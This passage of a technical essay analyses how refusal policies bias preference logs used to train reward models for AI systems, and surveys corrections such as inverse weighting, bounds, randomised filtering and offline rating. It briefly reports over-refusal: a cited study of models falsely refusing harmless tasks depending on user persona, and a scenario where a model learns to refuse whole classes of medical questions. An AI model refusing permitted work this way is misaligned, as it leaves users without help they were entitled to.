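Refusals also change how often each pair appears, which changes the weights that Pukdee and colleagues describe in Bradley-Terry training. In the three-output example from Shirali and colleagues, a policy that blocked the third output half the time would cut that output's share of the samples from 4% to about 2%, enough to move the top rank from the first output to the second.

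The log provides no direct evidence about the rewards of refused outputs. If a reward function fits the log, changing the reward it gives a refused output from −5 to 5 leaves the probability of every recorded vote the same, because none of the votes involves that output. The output's reward is therefore not identified unless we assume a formula that links it to the rewards of accepted outputs.

Such a formula can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose a policy scores outputs for hazardous detail from 0 to 1 and refuses everything above 0.3. Among accepted outputs, people like detail, and each extra 0.1 raises the reward by 1. A linear reward model would then predict that the most hazardous outputs have a reward 7 points above the best accepted ones. People might find those outputs appalling, but the log would contain no votes on them to correct the prediction. The formula is least reliable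 for the feature that the policy uses to refuse, because the log covers only part of that feature's range.

A refusal policy may also depend only on the prompt. The log then contains every candidate for some prompts and none for others. Comparisons on the logged prompts identify as much as they would with no refusals. But no prompt has one accepted and one refused candidate, so the formula based on one-sided pairs would return a refusal share of 0% however many prompts the model refuses.

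### When refusal depends on the user

The proof fails if the policy responds to something about the user that is related to their tastes. Suppose that half of users prefer y to y' with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Overall, y should win 50% of the vote. But the policy refuses the first group 80% of the time and never refuses the second, so the log contains a vote from one in five of the first group and from everyone in the second. The share of recorded votes for y is

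(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.14/0.6 = 0.233.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would place y about 1.2 below y', although the population is evenly split. More votes would only make the analyst more confident in this wrong estimate. The log would look the same if the policy never refused anyone and every user preferred y with probability 0.233.

In general, the recorded share equals the true share plus

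Cov(acceptance, preference) / (average acceptance),

where the covariance is between a user's chance of getting both outputs and their chance of preferring y. In the example, this is −0.16/0.6, or about −0.27. If the policy refused both groups equally often, the covariance would be zero and the votes would be unbiased. The size of the error therefore depends on whether refusals track tastes, and a high refusal share is not enough to cause it.

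The distribution of tastes among the logged voters changes too. The first group is half of the population but only a sixth of the voters in the log. Even three-way choices would identify at most the distribution among the people the policy served. They might not identify even that, because people with different tastes would no longer see the same mix of outputs.

There is evidence that refusals vary with what a model learns about the user. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task, after giving the model a sociodemographic persona to adopt. It also examines the effects of the task, the model and the wording of the prompt. Across models, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 87% on a task that asks how offensive a text is, and from 0% to 13% on a task about logical relations between sentences. These ranges combine several causes, so they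 don't measure the effect of personas alone.

The context a developer keeps can determine whether a refusal policy depends only on the recorded text or also on the user. If a persona is part of the recorded prompt, the policy has used only recorded text, and the votes for each full prompt are unbiased. If the persona came from a system prompt or an account profile that the developer later removed, two users with the same recorded prompt may have faced different policies, which can bias the votes.

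Developers can create a similar effect by sending sensitive prompts only to annotators who agree to see them, since the people voting on those prompts may then have unusual tastes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that standard reward modelling treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one fixed preference function. Under that assumption, a change in who votes looks like a change in which output is better.

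Testing for this kind of selection would be useful but may be difficult. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, discusses studies in which people leave some comparisons blank, and warns that it may take a very large number of observations to tell whether the blanks are completely random or related to the missing answers. Researchers in those studies at least know which comparisons are blank, whereas an accepted-only log doesn't show which outputs are missing.

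### Random refusals

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested how consistently AI models refuse to alter photographs of people, repeating each request five times under identical conditions. Gemini refused less often than GPT, and its decisions were more consistent. GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. The models refused requests involving the word "gay" more often than those involving "straight", so the refusals weren't purely random.

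Randomness of this kind helps with identification. Suppose a policy accepts y with probability 0.2 each time it comes up, always accepts y', and makes each decision independently of the user's tastes. One in five attempted comparisons then enters the log. Because acceptance is unrelated to the vote, the proof for text-only refusal still applies, and the logged comparisons are a fair sample of all attempted comparisons. With unlimited data, we can learn the probability that y beats y' as well as if the policy had never refused.

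If the policy accepts y with probability zero, no amount of data will include a comparison involving y. Identification therefore depends on whether the probability of acceptance is positive, while its size affects only how much data we need. To collect 100 comparisons between two outputs that the policy accepts 20% of the time, a developer would need about 2,500 attempts. If the policy accepts each output only 0.1% of the time, the developer would need about 100 million, which may be too many to be practical.

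A small chance of acceptance is hard to distinguish from none. A policy that accepts a request 20% of the time will refuse it five times in a row in 33% of five-attempt tests. After 300 refusals in a row, an acceptance rate of 1% is still just about compatible with the evidence at the usual 95% level.

Language models complicate the argument because they rarely write exactly the same answer twice. When a model refuses, there may be no finished answer to compare, only the one it would otherwise have written. If refusal is unrelated to what that answer would have been, the answers the model does give are representative of the missing ones. That seems plausible if refusals are random and occur before the model starts an answer, but less so if the model begins reasoning about an answer and stops when the content becomes dangerous, because the missing answers would then be systematically different.

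If the policy refuses at random, with the same probability for every candidate, the accepted outputs have the same reward distribution as all candidates, and applying the auction identity would introduce an error. If the probability of acceptance varies between outputs but is known and never zero, weighting the accepted outputs can correct the distribution.

### A threshold that moves

The auction theorems for varying numbers of bidders assume that the reserve price screens out the same share α of potential bidders in every auction. Qi also analyses a case in which that share varies across auctions. Each potential bidder knows what the item is worth to them but must pay a cost c to take part, for example to prepare a bid. Those with low values stay out, and the lowest value that makes entry worthwhile depends on how many rivals they expect.

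Let V(α) be the value at percentile α of potential bidders, so that 60% of them have values below V(0.6). The person who is just indifferent about entering can win only if everyone else stays out, which has probability α^(N−1). They would then pay the reserve price R. Their expected gain must equal the cost of entry:

[V(α) − R]α^(N−1) = c.

Suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, there is no reserve price, and entry costs $36. With two potential bidders, α is 60%, because someone who values the item at $60 wins it for nothing 60% of the time, an expected gain of $36 that just covers the entry cost. With three potential bidders, α rises to 71%, and with five it rises to 82%. An analyst who assumed the same α for all three groups would be wrong, even though the entry cost and the distribution of values are the same for each.

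In a second-price auction with a known and fixed N, sale prices still identify everything above the entry point. In the example with two potential bidders, 75% of items sell at the reserve price of zero because only one person entered. Solving 2α/(1 + α) = 0.75 gives α = 60%. The lowest price among the other sales is $60, which is V(α), so the equation gives a cost of $60 × 0.6 = $36.

First-price sale prices don't identify α, because each alternative α can be paired with a cost c and a distribution of values that would produce the same prices. If c is known, α is identified. The table gives Qi's results for the cost and the distribution of values above the entry point.

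| Potential bidders (N) | What the analyst knows | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | Sale prices | Not identified | Point identified |
| Fixed and known | Sale prices and entry cost | Point identified | Point identified |
| Varies, known for each auction | Sale prices | Narrowed to finitely many answers | Point identified |
| Varies and unknown | Sale prices and number of active bidders | Point identified | Not identified |
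| Varies and unknown | Sale prices, number of active bidders and entry cost | Point identified | Point identified if N is always at least 2 |

Qi shows the failure in the fourth row using two populations that produce identical second-price data. One is the example above, with two potential bidders in every auction. In the other, values are spread evenly from $20 to $100, entry costs $30, and two ninths of auctions have only one potential bidder. In both populations, three quarters of sales have a single active bidder, and when two people bid, their values are spread evenly from $60 to $100. An analyst who knows the entry cost can get V(α) for N = 2 from the lowest price among sales with two active bidders, then use the entry equation to find α.

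The analogy with refusals is limited because outputs don't choose whether to enter, so there is no entry equation to solve, and sampling more candidates doesn't make a fixed filter stricter. But we still can't treat α as constant just because the underlying distribution is constant. Qi's theorems also show that a moving threshold can be manageable if we know the rule that moves it. For a refusal policy, the training procedure and its data would play the role of the entry cost, and a developer may have these but an outside analyst usually doesn't.

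Without that rule, an analyst comparing two versions of a policy may learn only how strict they are relative to each other. Suppose each version refuses outputs below its own reward threshold, and the log records the version and the rewards on a common scale. If the first version refuses 20% of candidates and the second refuses 50%, then 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the outputs that the first accepts would also pass the second. The figure would be the same if the versions refused 60% and 75%, since 0.25/0.4 is also 62.5%. If the log doesn't record the version, it mixes outputs from the two, and the analyst may not notice that the threshold has moved.

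### When the policy learns from the votes

Refusal policies often change because developers train them on human feedback. Annotators vote against some kinds of output, the developer trains the model to avoid them, and the next round of votes covers only what the new model produces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists a common problem with preference data, which is that a trained model may write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. With refusals, whole categories of response may also disappear.

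Suppose a developer compares each output with others ten times and drops it if it wins four or fewer. An output that wins 60% of its comparisons in the long run will still be dropped 17% of the time through bad luck alone. When this happens, the output has won an average of 3.6 of its ten comparisons, and because the developer never compares it again, its record continues to make it look poor.

Later votes tend to correct the opposite mistake of keeping a weak output. An output that wins only 40% of its comparisons has a 37% chance of winning at least five of the first ten and staying in use, but further votes then reveal its true win rate. If a developer tested many outputs that all win 60% of the time, the survivors' records would approach 60% while the dropped outputs' records stayed at an average of 36%, for an overall average of about 56%. The policy is therefore biased against outputs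 with early bad luck, even though no annotator is biased.

Here an early estimation error becomes an identification failure because it stops data from accumulating on the dropped output. The log can gain votes without limit, but that output will still have only ten. If the developer waited for 100 comparisons and then dropped outputs with 40 or fewer wins, the chance of losing this one would fall below one in 10,000. If the developer instead applied the original rule afresh to every block of ten comparisons, the chance would rise to 60% after five blocks.

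Each individual vote is still unbiased when the policy learns from earlier votes, as long as the policy doesn't depend on the next voter's tastes. The proof for text-only refusal applies at each step if we hold the earlier votes fixed. But this requires the developer to keep the votes on outputs that were later dropped. If a cleaned dataset omits them, the win rate in the first ten votes on the surviving outputs is 65% instead of 60%, because only outputs with good early records are left.

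A language model learns patterns that apply to many outputs, so it doesn't drop them one at a time. An unlucky set of votes on a few answers about medication could teach it to refuse a whole class of medical questions. Later users would then vote on refusal messages instead of answers, so the model would have no data from which to learn that refusing was a mistake.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adjusts a reward model as the outputs change by reweighting existing comparisons to better represent the current model's outputs. Reweighting can help when the old data include some outputs of the relevant kind, but it can't supply comparisons that nobody made.

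## Which extra records or experiments would restore identification?

Developers can avoid many of these identification failures by keeping more records or collecting extra data. The easiest fix is to count refusals, and the most demanding ones require human judgments of refused outputs or repeated choices by the same people.

We can try most of the remedies on the earlier example of two equally large groups of users, where y wins 23.3% of the logged votes instead of the true 50%. The policy refuses 80% of the comparisons attempted by y-leaning users, who prefer y with probability 0.9, and none of those attempted by the others, who prefer y with probability 0.1. The log therefore contains 60% of the attempted comparisons.

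### Counting refusals

Let L be the event that a person prefers y. By the law of total probability,

P(L) = P(L | accepted) · P(accepted) + P(L | refused) · P(refused).

A count of refusals gives us every term on the right-hand side except P(L | refused), which must lie between 0 and 1. The accepted comparisons contribute 0.233 × 0.6 = 0.14 and the refused ones contribute between 0 and 0.4, so the true probability is between 0.14 and 0.54. The width of this range equals the share of missing comparisons, so more votes wouldn't narrow it. Without the count, the missing share could be anything below 100%, and the range is 0 to 1.

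*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives worst-case bounds for missing data. To apply them to a particular pair, a developer has to count the attempted comparisons of that pair. With only an overall refusal count, the developer can bound only an overall figure, such as how often one model's answers beat another's.

The bounds can show which output most people prefer if refusals are rare enough. When 5% of comparisons are missing, y certainly has majority support if it wins more than about 53% of the logged votes. That threshold rises to 62.5% when 20% are missing and about 83% when 40% are missing. Once half are missing, no win rate is high enough.

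Some statisticians have rejected bounds this wide. By Manski's account, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of survey nonresponse in 1954, but Cochran wrote in 1977 that the values it gave were too large to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that data are *missing at random*, which here would mean that refusals are unrelated to preferences. This gives a single figure, 23.3%, which is wrong. Manski argues that the missing-at-random assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments, and recommends starting with weak assumptions and seeing what each stronger one adds. For example, a developer might assume that refused users like y at least as much as the users in the log do, which narrows the range to between 23.3% and 54%.

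The same reasoning applies to the distribution of reward over outputs. In the earlier case, a filter refuses half of all candidates and a third of the accepted ones have a reward below 0, so between 17% and 67% of all candidates have a reward below 0. A count of refused outputs can't bound the average reward under Bradley-Terry, since a refused output's reward could be any number, but it can bound the average rating on a fixed scale. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives the formula for ratings from 1 to M, where the width of the range of possible averages is M − 1 times the missing share. If accepted outputs average 4 out of 5 and 40% of outputs are missing, the overall average is between 2.8 and 4.4.

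### Recording which outputs were on offer

A log may show what someone chose without showing what else they could have chosen. This could happen if a user generates several replies and keeps one, while a filter removes some of the others. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) studies what an analyst can still learn in such cases. It assumes that the analyst knows the full list of possible options and the smallest number of them that anyone could choose from, which must be at least two. A person's available options may be related to their tastes in any way, so the method allows for a refusal policy that responds to the user.

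Suppose there are three possible outputs, A, B and C, and 40% of people choose C. If everyone had at least two options, each person who chose C preferred it to at least one other output, so at least 40% of people don't rank C last. But we can't say how many rank it first. It could be everyone, if the filter removed C for everyone who chose something else, or nobody, if the filter removed a better output for each person who chose C.

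The choices of people who had only one option contain no information about their preferences. If everyone might have had only one option, the data imply nothing about preferences. But if 40% of people picked C and we know that at most 10% had a single option, then at least 30% picked C over another option, so at least 30% don't rank it last.

Barseghyan and colleagues get tighter results by assuming a formula for preferences with a few unknown parameters and combining inequalities like these across people with different recorded characteristics. They apply the method to households' choices of car insurance deductible. The data are compatible with low levels of risk aversion, and at least a quarter of households are effectively risk neutral. The choices of more than three in four households can be explained only if those households did not have, or did not consider, some of the deductibles.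 An analyst who assumed that everyone considered every deductible would have to attribute those choices to tastes alone.

Saving the list of outputs shown to each person is easy and makes these bounds unnecessary. These lists identify people's preferences among the outputs they saw, but not how they would judge outputs that the filter always removes.

### Saving acceptance probabilities

If a developer records each comparison's probability of entering the log, an analyst can correct the votes by weighting each one by the inverse of that probability. In the example, the policy accepts y-leaning users with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 1, so their votes get weights of 5 and 1. Out of 1,000 attempted comparisons, the log contains 100 votes from y-leaning users and 500 from the others. The weighted share for y is

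(5 × 100 × 0.9 + 1 × 500 × 0.1) / (5 × 100 + 1 × 500) = 500/1,000 = 0.5.

Inverse weighting identifies the probability that y beats y', and the same weights correct the distribution of tastes among voters. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025), which uses inverse weighting for a different purpose, states that the probabilities must be correct and that every relevant case must have a probability above zero.

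Weighting reduces precision because a few votes with large weights can dominate the result. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The table shows how it falls as the policy accepts fewer y-leaning users, again with 1,000 attempted comparisons.

| Acceptance probability for y-leaning users | Their expected votes | Weight | Total votes in the log | Effective sample size |
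|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 5 | 600 | 333 |
| 2% | 10 | 50 | 510 | 39 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 500 | 501 | 4 |

In the last row, the log has a 37% chance of containing no votes from y-leaning users. The weighted share would then be about 10%, and nothing in the log would reveal the error. If the probability is exactly zero, this happens every time.

A filter with a fixed cutoff accepts each output with probability 0 or 1, so every logged vote gets a weight of 1 and weighting has no effect. Weighting needs a policy with some randomness. A developer can estimate that policy's acceptance probabilities by running the same request many times with the same user context.

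Estimated probabilities may leave out whatever links refusals to preferences. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using a case where the rate over all problems was known. It examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, which evaluators may run only on problems the model solved. The rate being studied was 50.7% over all problems but about 58% over the solved ones. Weighting by the estimated probability of solving a problem, given its number of steps, reduced the gap by only 23%, and a more flexible estimate of that probability reduced it by 34%. The largest weight was under 4, so a few extreme weights can't explain the failure. The number of steps evidently captured only part of the difference between solved and unsolved problems.

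Researchers have begun to use inverse weighting for reward models. People give feedback more often when they feel strongly, so *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, weights clicks, copies and upvotes by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on a response. The paper reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a trained model behaves. The method also corrects for errors in the feedback, so weighting may account for only part of these gains.

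### Keeping records of refused cases

A developer can also save what is known about each refused case, such as the prompt, the user's group, and any output the model wrote. An analyst can then both predict the missing votes and weight the recorded ones.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two. It predicts a preference for every attempted comparison, logged or refused. For each logged vote, it adds to the prediction the vote minus the prediction, multiplied by the inverse weight. It then averages the results over all attempts. The estimate is correct if either the predictions or the weights are correct, as the example shows.

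| Predicted preference for y | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right (90% and 10%) | Wrong (1.67 for everyone) | 50% |
| Wrong (30% for everyone) | Right (5 and 1) | 50% |
| Wrong (30% for everyone) | Wrong (1.67 for everyone) | 23% |

When both are wrong, we are back to the uncorrected figure.

Two recent papers apply this idea to preference data, but they address errors in the assumed models, not refused outputs. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a training method that remains consistent if either the model of human preferences or the model of how the outputs were generated is correct. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds an auxiliary preference model, mainly to make reward estimates less noisy.

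The closest experiment on missing feedback is in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studies users who copy a response only if they like it and bother to act. A response that nobody copied may therefore still be good. The researchers converted the ratings in three datasets to likes and dislikes and simulated which likes would lead to a copy. They then trained reward models on the copies and tested them against the true labels. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

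| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied response as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM, the paper's method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Standard corrections did worse than no correction in three of the six cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the corrections' weak results to their still treating uncopied responses as disliked, as adapted here. ImplicitRM instead estimates, for each uncopied response, the probability that the user liked it and the probability that the user would have acted. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, its R² was higher than with no correction by about 0.65 when 10% of liked responses led to a copy, and by about 0.10 when 90% did.

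The paper proves that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but copies alone don't identify those probabilities. If users copy a response 30% of the time, 60% might like it and half of those copy it, or 30% might like it and all of them copy it. The model's likelihood depends only on the product of the probability of liking a response and the probability of copying it if liked, so swapping the two doesn't change the fit. The good results presumably depend on how the networks generalise and how they were trained, and may not carry over to real users. The method also needs the text of uncopied responses, but a refused output often leaves no text.

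### Using a model to score the missing cases

A language model can read the saved cases and guess how each refused user would have voted. Treating these guesses as real votes would add the model's errors to the estimate, but Chen and colleagues show how to use the guesses without assuming they are accurate. They assume instead that, among people with the same true preference and recorded characteristics, the guesses don't depend on whether the vote is missing.

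In the example, suppose that a model guesses the preferences of logged voters correctly 80% of the time, whichever output they prefer. Among refused users, it guesses that 74% prefer y. If s is the true share, then

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.74,

so s is 90%. Adding 0.4 × 0.9 to the 0.14 from the logged votes gives the correct total of 0.5. Taking the guesses at face value would give 0.44.

With more than two possible answers, the guesses may only narrow the range of possible distributions. For example, a yes-or-no guess generally can't determine the distribution of a five-point rating. Chen and colleagues tested the method on real customer-service conversations with simulated missing ratings. The model's scores narrowed the worst-case ranges by about 89%. The midpoints of the narrowed ranges had about 41% less error than estimates from standard methods for data whose absence depends on the missing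 value.

The assumption fails if the guesses draw on something that affects refusals directly. In the example, if a model used each user's profile to predict y for every y-leaning user, the same calculation would imply that over 150% of refused users prefer y. That result is clearly impossible, but a milder violation could give a wrong answer that looks plausible. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking the model about the quality of the interaction and withholding personal histories and demographics. They also provide a sensitivity analysis that widens the range according to how badly the assumption might fail.

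Weighting won't remove the bias if refusals and preferences share a cause that nobody recorded. The subtitle of *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) is "Selection on Unobservables Defeats Importance Weighting". *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) reviews the same problem in genetic studies, whose volunteers differ from the wider population. Inverse weighting handles measured causes of participation, while Heckman's correction can handle unmeasured ones if its model of selection is right. In one of the review's examples, researchers applied the correction to intelligence scores in UK Biobank, a large health database, and used participants' tendency to skip questionnaire items to model whose scores were missing.

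### Changing refusals at random

A developer can also create a source of refusals unrelated to preferences. Suppose a coin toss assigns each comparison to either the original policy or one that never refuses y-leaning users and refuses everyone else 80% of the time.

| Policy | Comparisons logged | Logged votes for y, as a share of all attempts | Possible values of the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
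| Refuses 80% of y-leaning users | 60% | 14% | 14% to 54% |
| Refuses 80% of the other users | 60% | 46% | 46% to 86% |

Because the coin toss is unrelated to anyone's preferences, both ranges describe the same population. The true probability must lie in both, which puts it between 46% and 54%. The analyst doesn't need to know anyone's group or any individual acceptance probability, even though each policy refuses 40% of comparisons. (This combines Manski's bounds with an exclusion restriction, and isn't a published result about refusals.)

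Two policies that differ only in strictness are less informative together. If the second policy refuses 40% of y-leaning users instead of 80%, and nobody else, its range is 32% to 52%. This lies inside the original range, so the stricter policy adds nothing to the bounds. But, as with a lower cutoff on reward, comparing their logs reveals the preferences of the users affected by the change. The lenient policy records an additional 20% of all attempted comparisons, and recorded votes for y rise from 14% to 32% of all attempts. If the lenient policy accepts everything the strict one does, the newly served users therefore choose y 90% of the time.

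Switching the filter off for a random 1% of requests would provide a small complete log. With 100,000 attempted comparisons, the log would contain about 1,000 votes, enough to estimate the true probability with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. No responsible developer would do this for the most dangerous requests, so random thresholds are mainly useful for borderline cases. They can also fail if people change their behaviour after a refusal. For example, a user who rephrases a refused request creates a comparison that wouldn't otherwise exist. Assigning each user to one policy throughout makes such effects easier to detect, because the analyst can compare everything the two groups do.

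To identify the distribution of reward over outputs, a developer can randomly vary the number of candidates across prompts. The earlier method for best-of-N logs with two values of N fails if harder prompts get more candidates, and random assignment keeps the number of candidates from depending on difficulty.

An analyst who can't run an experiment can look for an accidental change in refusals, such as a filter outage. Boussim (2025), in *Correcting sample selection bias with categorical outcomes*, proves that exclusion restrictions can point identify the distribution of an outcome with several categories, without assuming a formula for it. A vote that allows ties is such an outcome. But the accidental change must be unrelated to preferences, which is hard to establish. If two countries have different filtering rules, their users may also have different tastes.

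Comparing successive versions of a model is usually weaker, because a new version changes the outputs as well as the refusals. Suppose the old version answers 60% of requests, the new one answers 80%, and both versions' answers have an average rating of 3.0. If the new version answers the original 60% exactly as before, the newly answered requests also average 3.0. But if it raises the average for the original 60% to 3.2, the newly answered requests average only 2.4. The overall averages can't distinguish these cases. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and changing only a separate filter.

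Random variation in which outputs are available can also help predict choices from a set that nobody has seen. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, calculate the highest and lowest choice shares compatible with the choices people made from other sets. Suppose people split evenly between each pair of A, B and C. If we allow any preferences, the share who would choose A from all three could be anything from 0% to 50%. It would be 0% if half ranked them B-A-C and half C-A-B. The paper also shows how to estimate such limits and their statistical uncertainty. If a refused output has never appeared in any set, however, its share could be anything from 0% to 100% unless we assume a formula that links preferences to its features.

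### Asking people to judge refused outputs

The most direct remedy is to show refused outputs to hired raters. Their comparisons between refused and accepted outputs identify preferences that reweighting cannot recover, and their ratings on a common scale fill in the part of the reward distribution below a threshold. Developers have collected similar data on a large scale. For example, PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three datasets in the ImplicitRM experiment, has over 30,000 dialogues annotated for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the severity of any harm scored from 0 to 3.

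This remedy also has the most serious practical drawbacks. Raters may have to read graphic or abusive material, and a file of refused outputs could be dangerous if it contains working instructions for an attack. Refused prompts may reveal users' health or legal troubles, and those users may not have agreed to let strangers read their prompts. Removing personal details protects users but can remove the context that explains their preferences. If the model refused before writing an answer, there is no output to rate, so the developer has to generate one with a version that doesn't refuse, and that version may write differently.

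Even with safe and complete data, the raters may have different preferences from the users they stand in for. In the example, every refused user is y-leaning and would choose y 90% of the time. If only 30% of the raters the developer hires are y-leaning, the raters would choose y 34% of the time. Combining their votes with the log gives 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.34, or about 28%, which is only slightly better than the uncorrected 23%.

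Advocates of offline rating can reply that a small sample is enough, which reduces the cost and the number of people exposed to harmful text. This holds if the sample is random and the raters represent the refused users. Suppose 100 such raters each judge one randomly chosen refused case. Their estimate of the refused users' preference for y would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. Because refused cases make up 40% of the total, this would add a standard error of 1.2 points to the overall estimate. The 100 judgments would therefore replace a range 40 points wide with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, not counting the error in the logged votes.

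A small sample is much less useful for rare outputs. If 1% of refused outputs would be catastrophic to release, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Developers can sample suspicious cases more heavily and then correct the average by weighting each case by the inverse of its sampling probability, which they know because they chose it.

A language model can extend a small sample by scoring every refused case. Human judgments of a random subset then correct the model's average error. Chen and colleagues describe this approach, called *prediction-powered inference*, as separate from their own work. Because the subset is random, the correction works even if the model's guesses are related to refusals. But the guesses improve the estimate only if they are accurate enough. With 100 human judgments and the 80% accurate model from earlier, the simplest version of the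 method would have a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 3 for the human judgments alone. The refused users agree with each other so often that the model's mistakes add more noise than its guesses remove.

### Following the same people across choices

Even if every refused output were judged, the data wouldn't fully identify the distribution of tastes across people if each person made only one choice. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) considers data in which different people choose from every possible subset of a list of options. These choices identify how many people have each ranking when the list has three options, but generally not when it has four or more.

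For example, half of one population might rank four outputs A-B-C-D and the other half B-A-D-C. In a second population, half might rank them A-B-D-C and half B-A-C-D. Each output's share of choices is the same in both populations, whatever subset we offer. But everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the first population, and D to C in the second. A developer who wanted to personalise a model would need to know which population it had.

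Sher and colleagues show how to bound the share of people with any given ranking, and prove that data on the same people choosing from different sets can point identify the full distribution. In the example, asking each person to choose between A and B and then between C and D would be enough. This requires more than repeating one comparison to measure noise, because the choices have to cover different outputs.

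Developers can help restore identification in a preference log by keeping a persistent identifier for each person and randomising which outputs that person sees. This is easier with hired raters than with public users, because raters are paid to complete a set list of comparisons. Kireyev finds that refusals can drive users away, so a developer who follows only the public users who keep returning may miss the people whose requests the model refuses most often.
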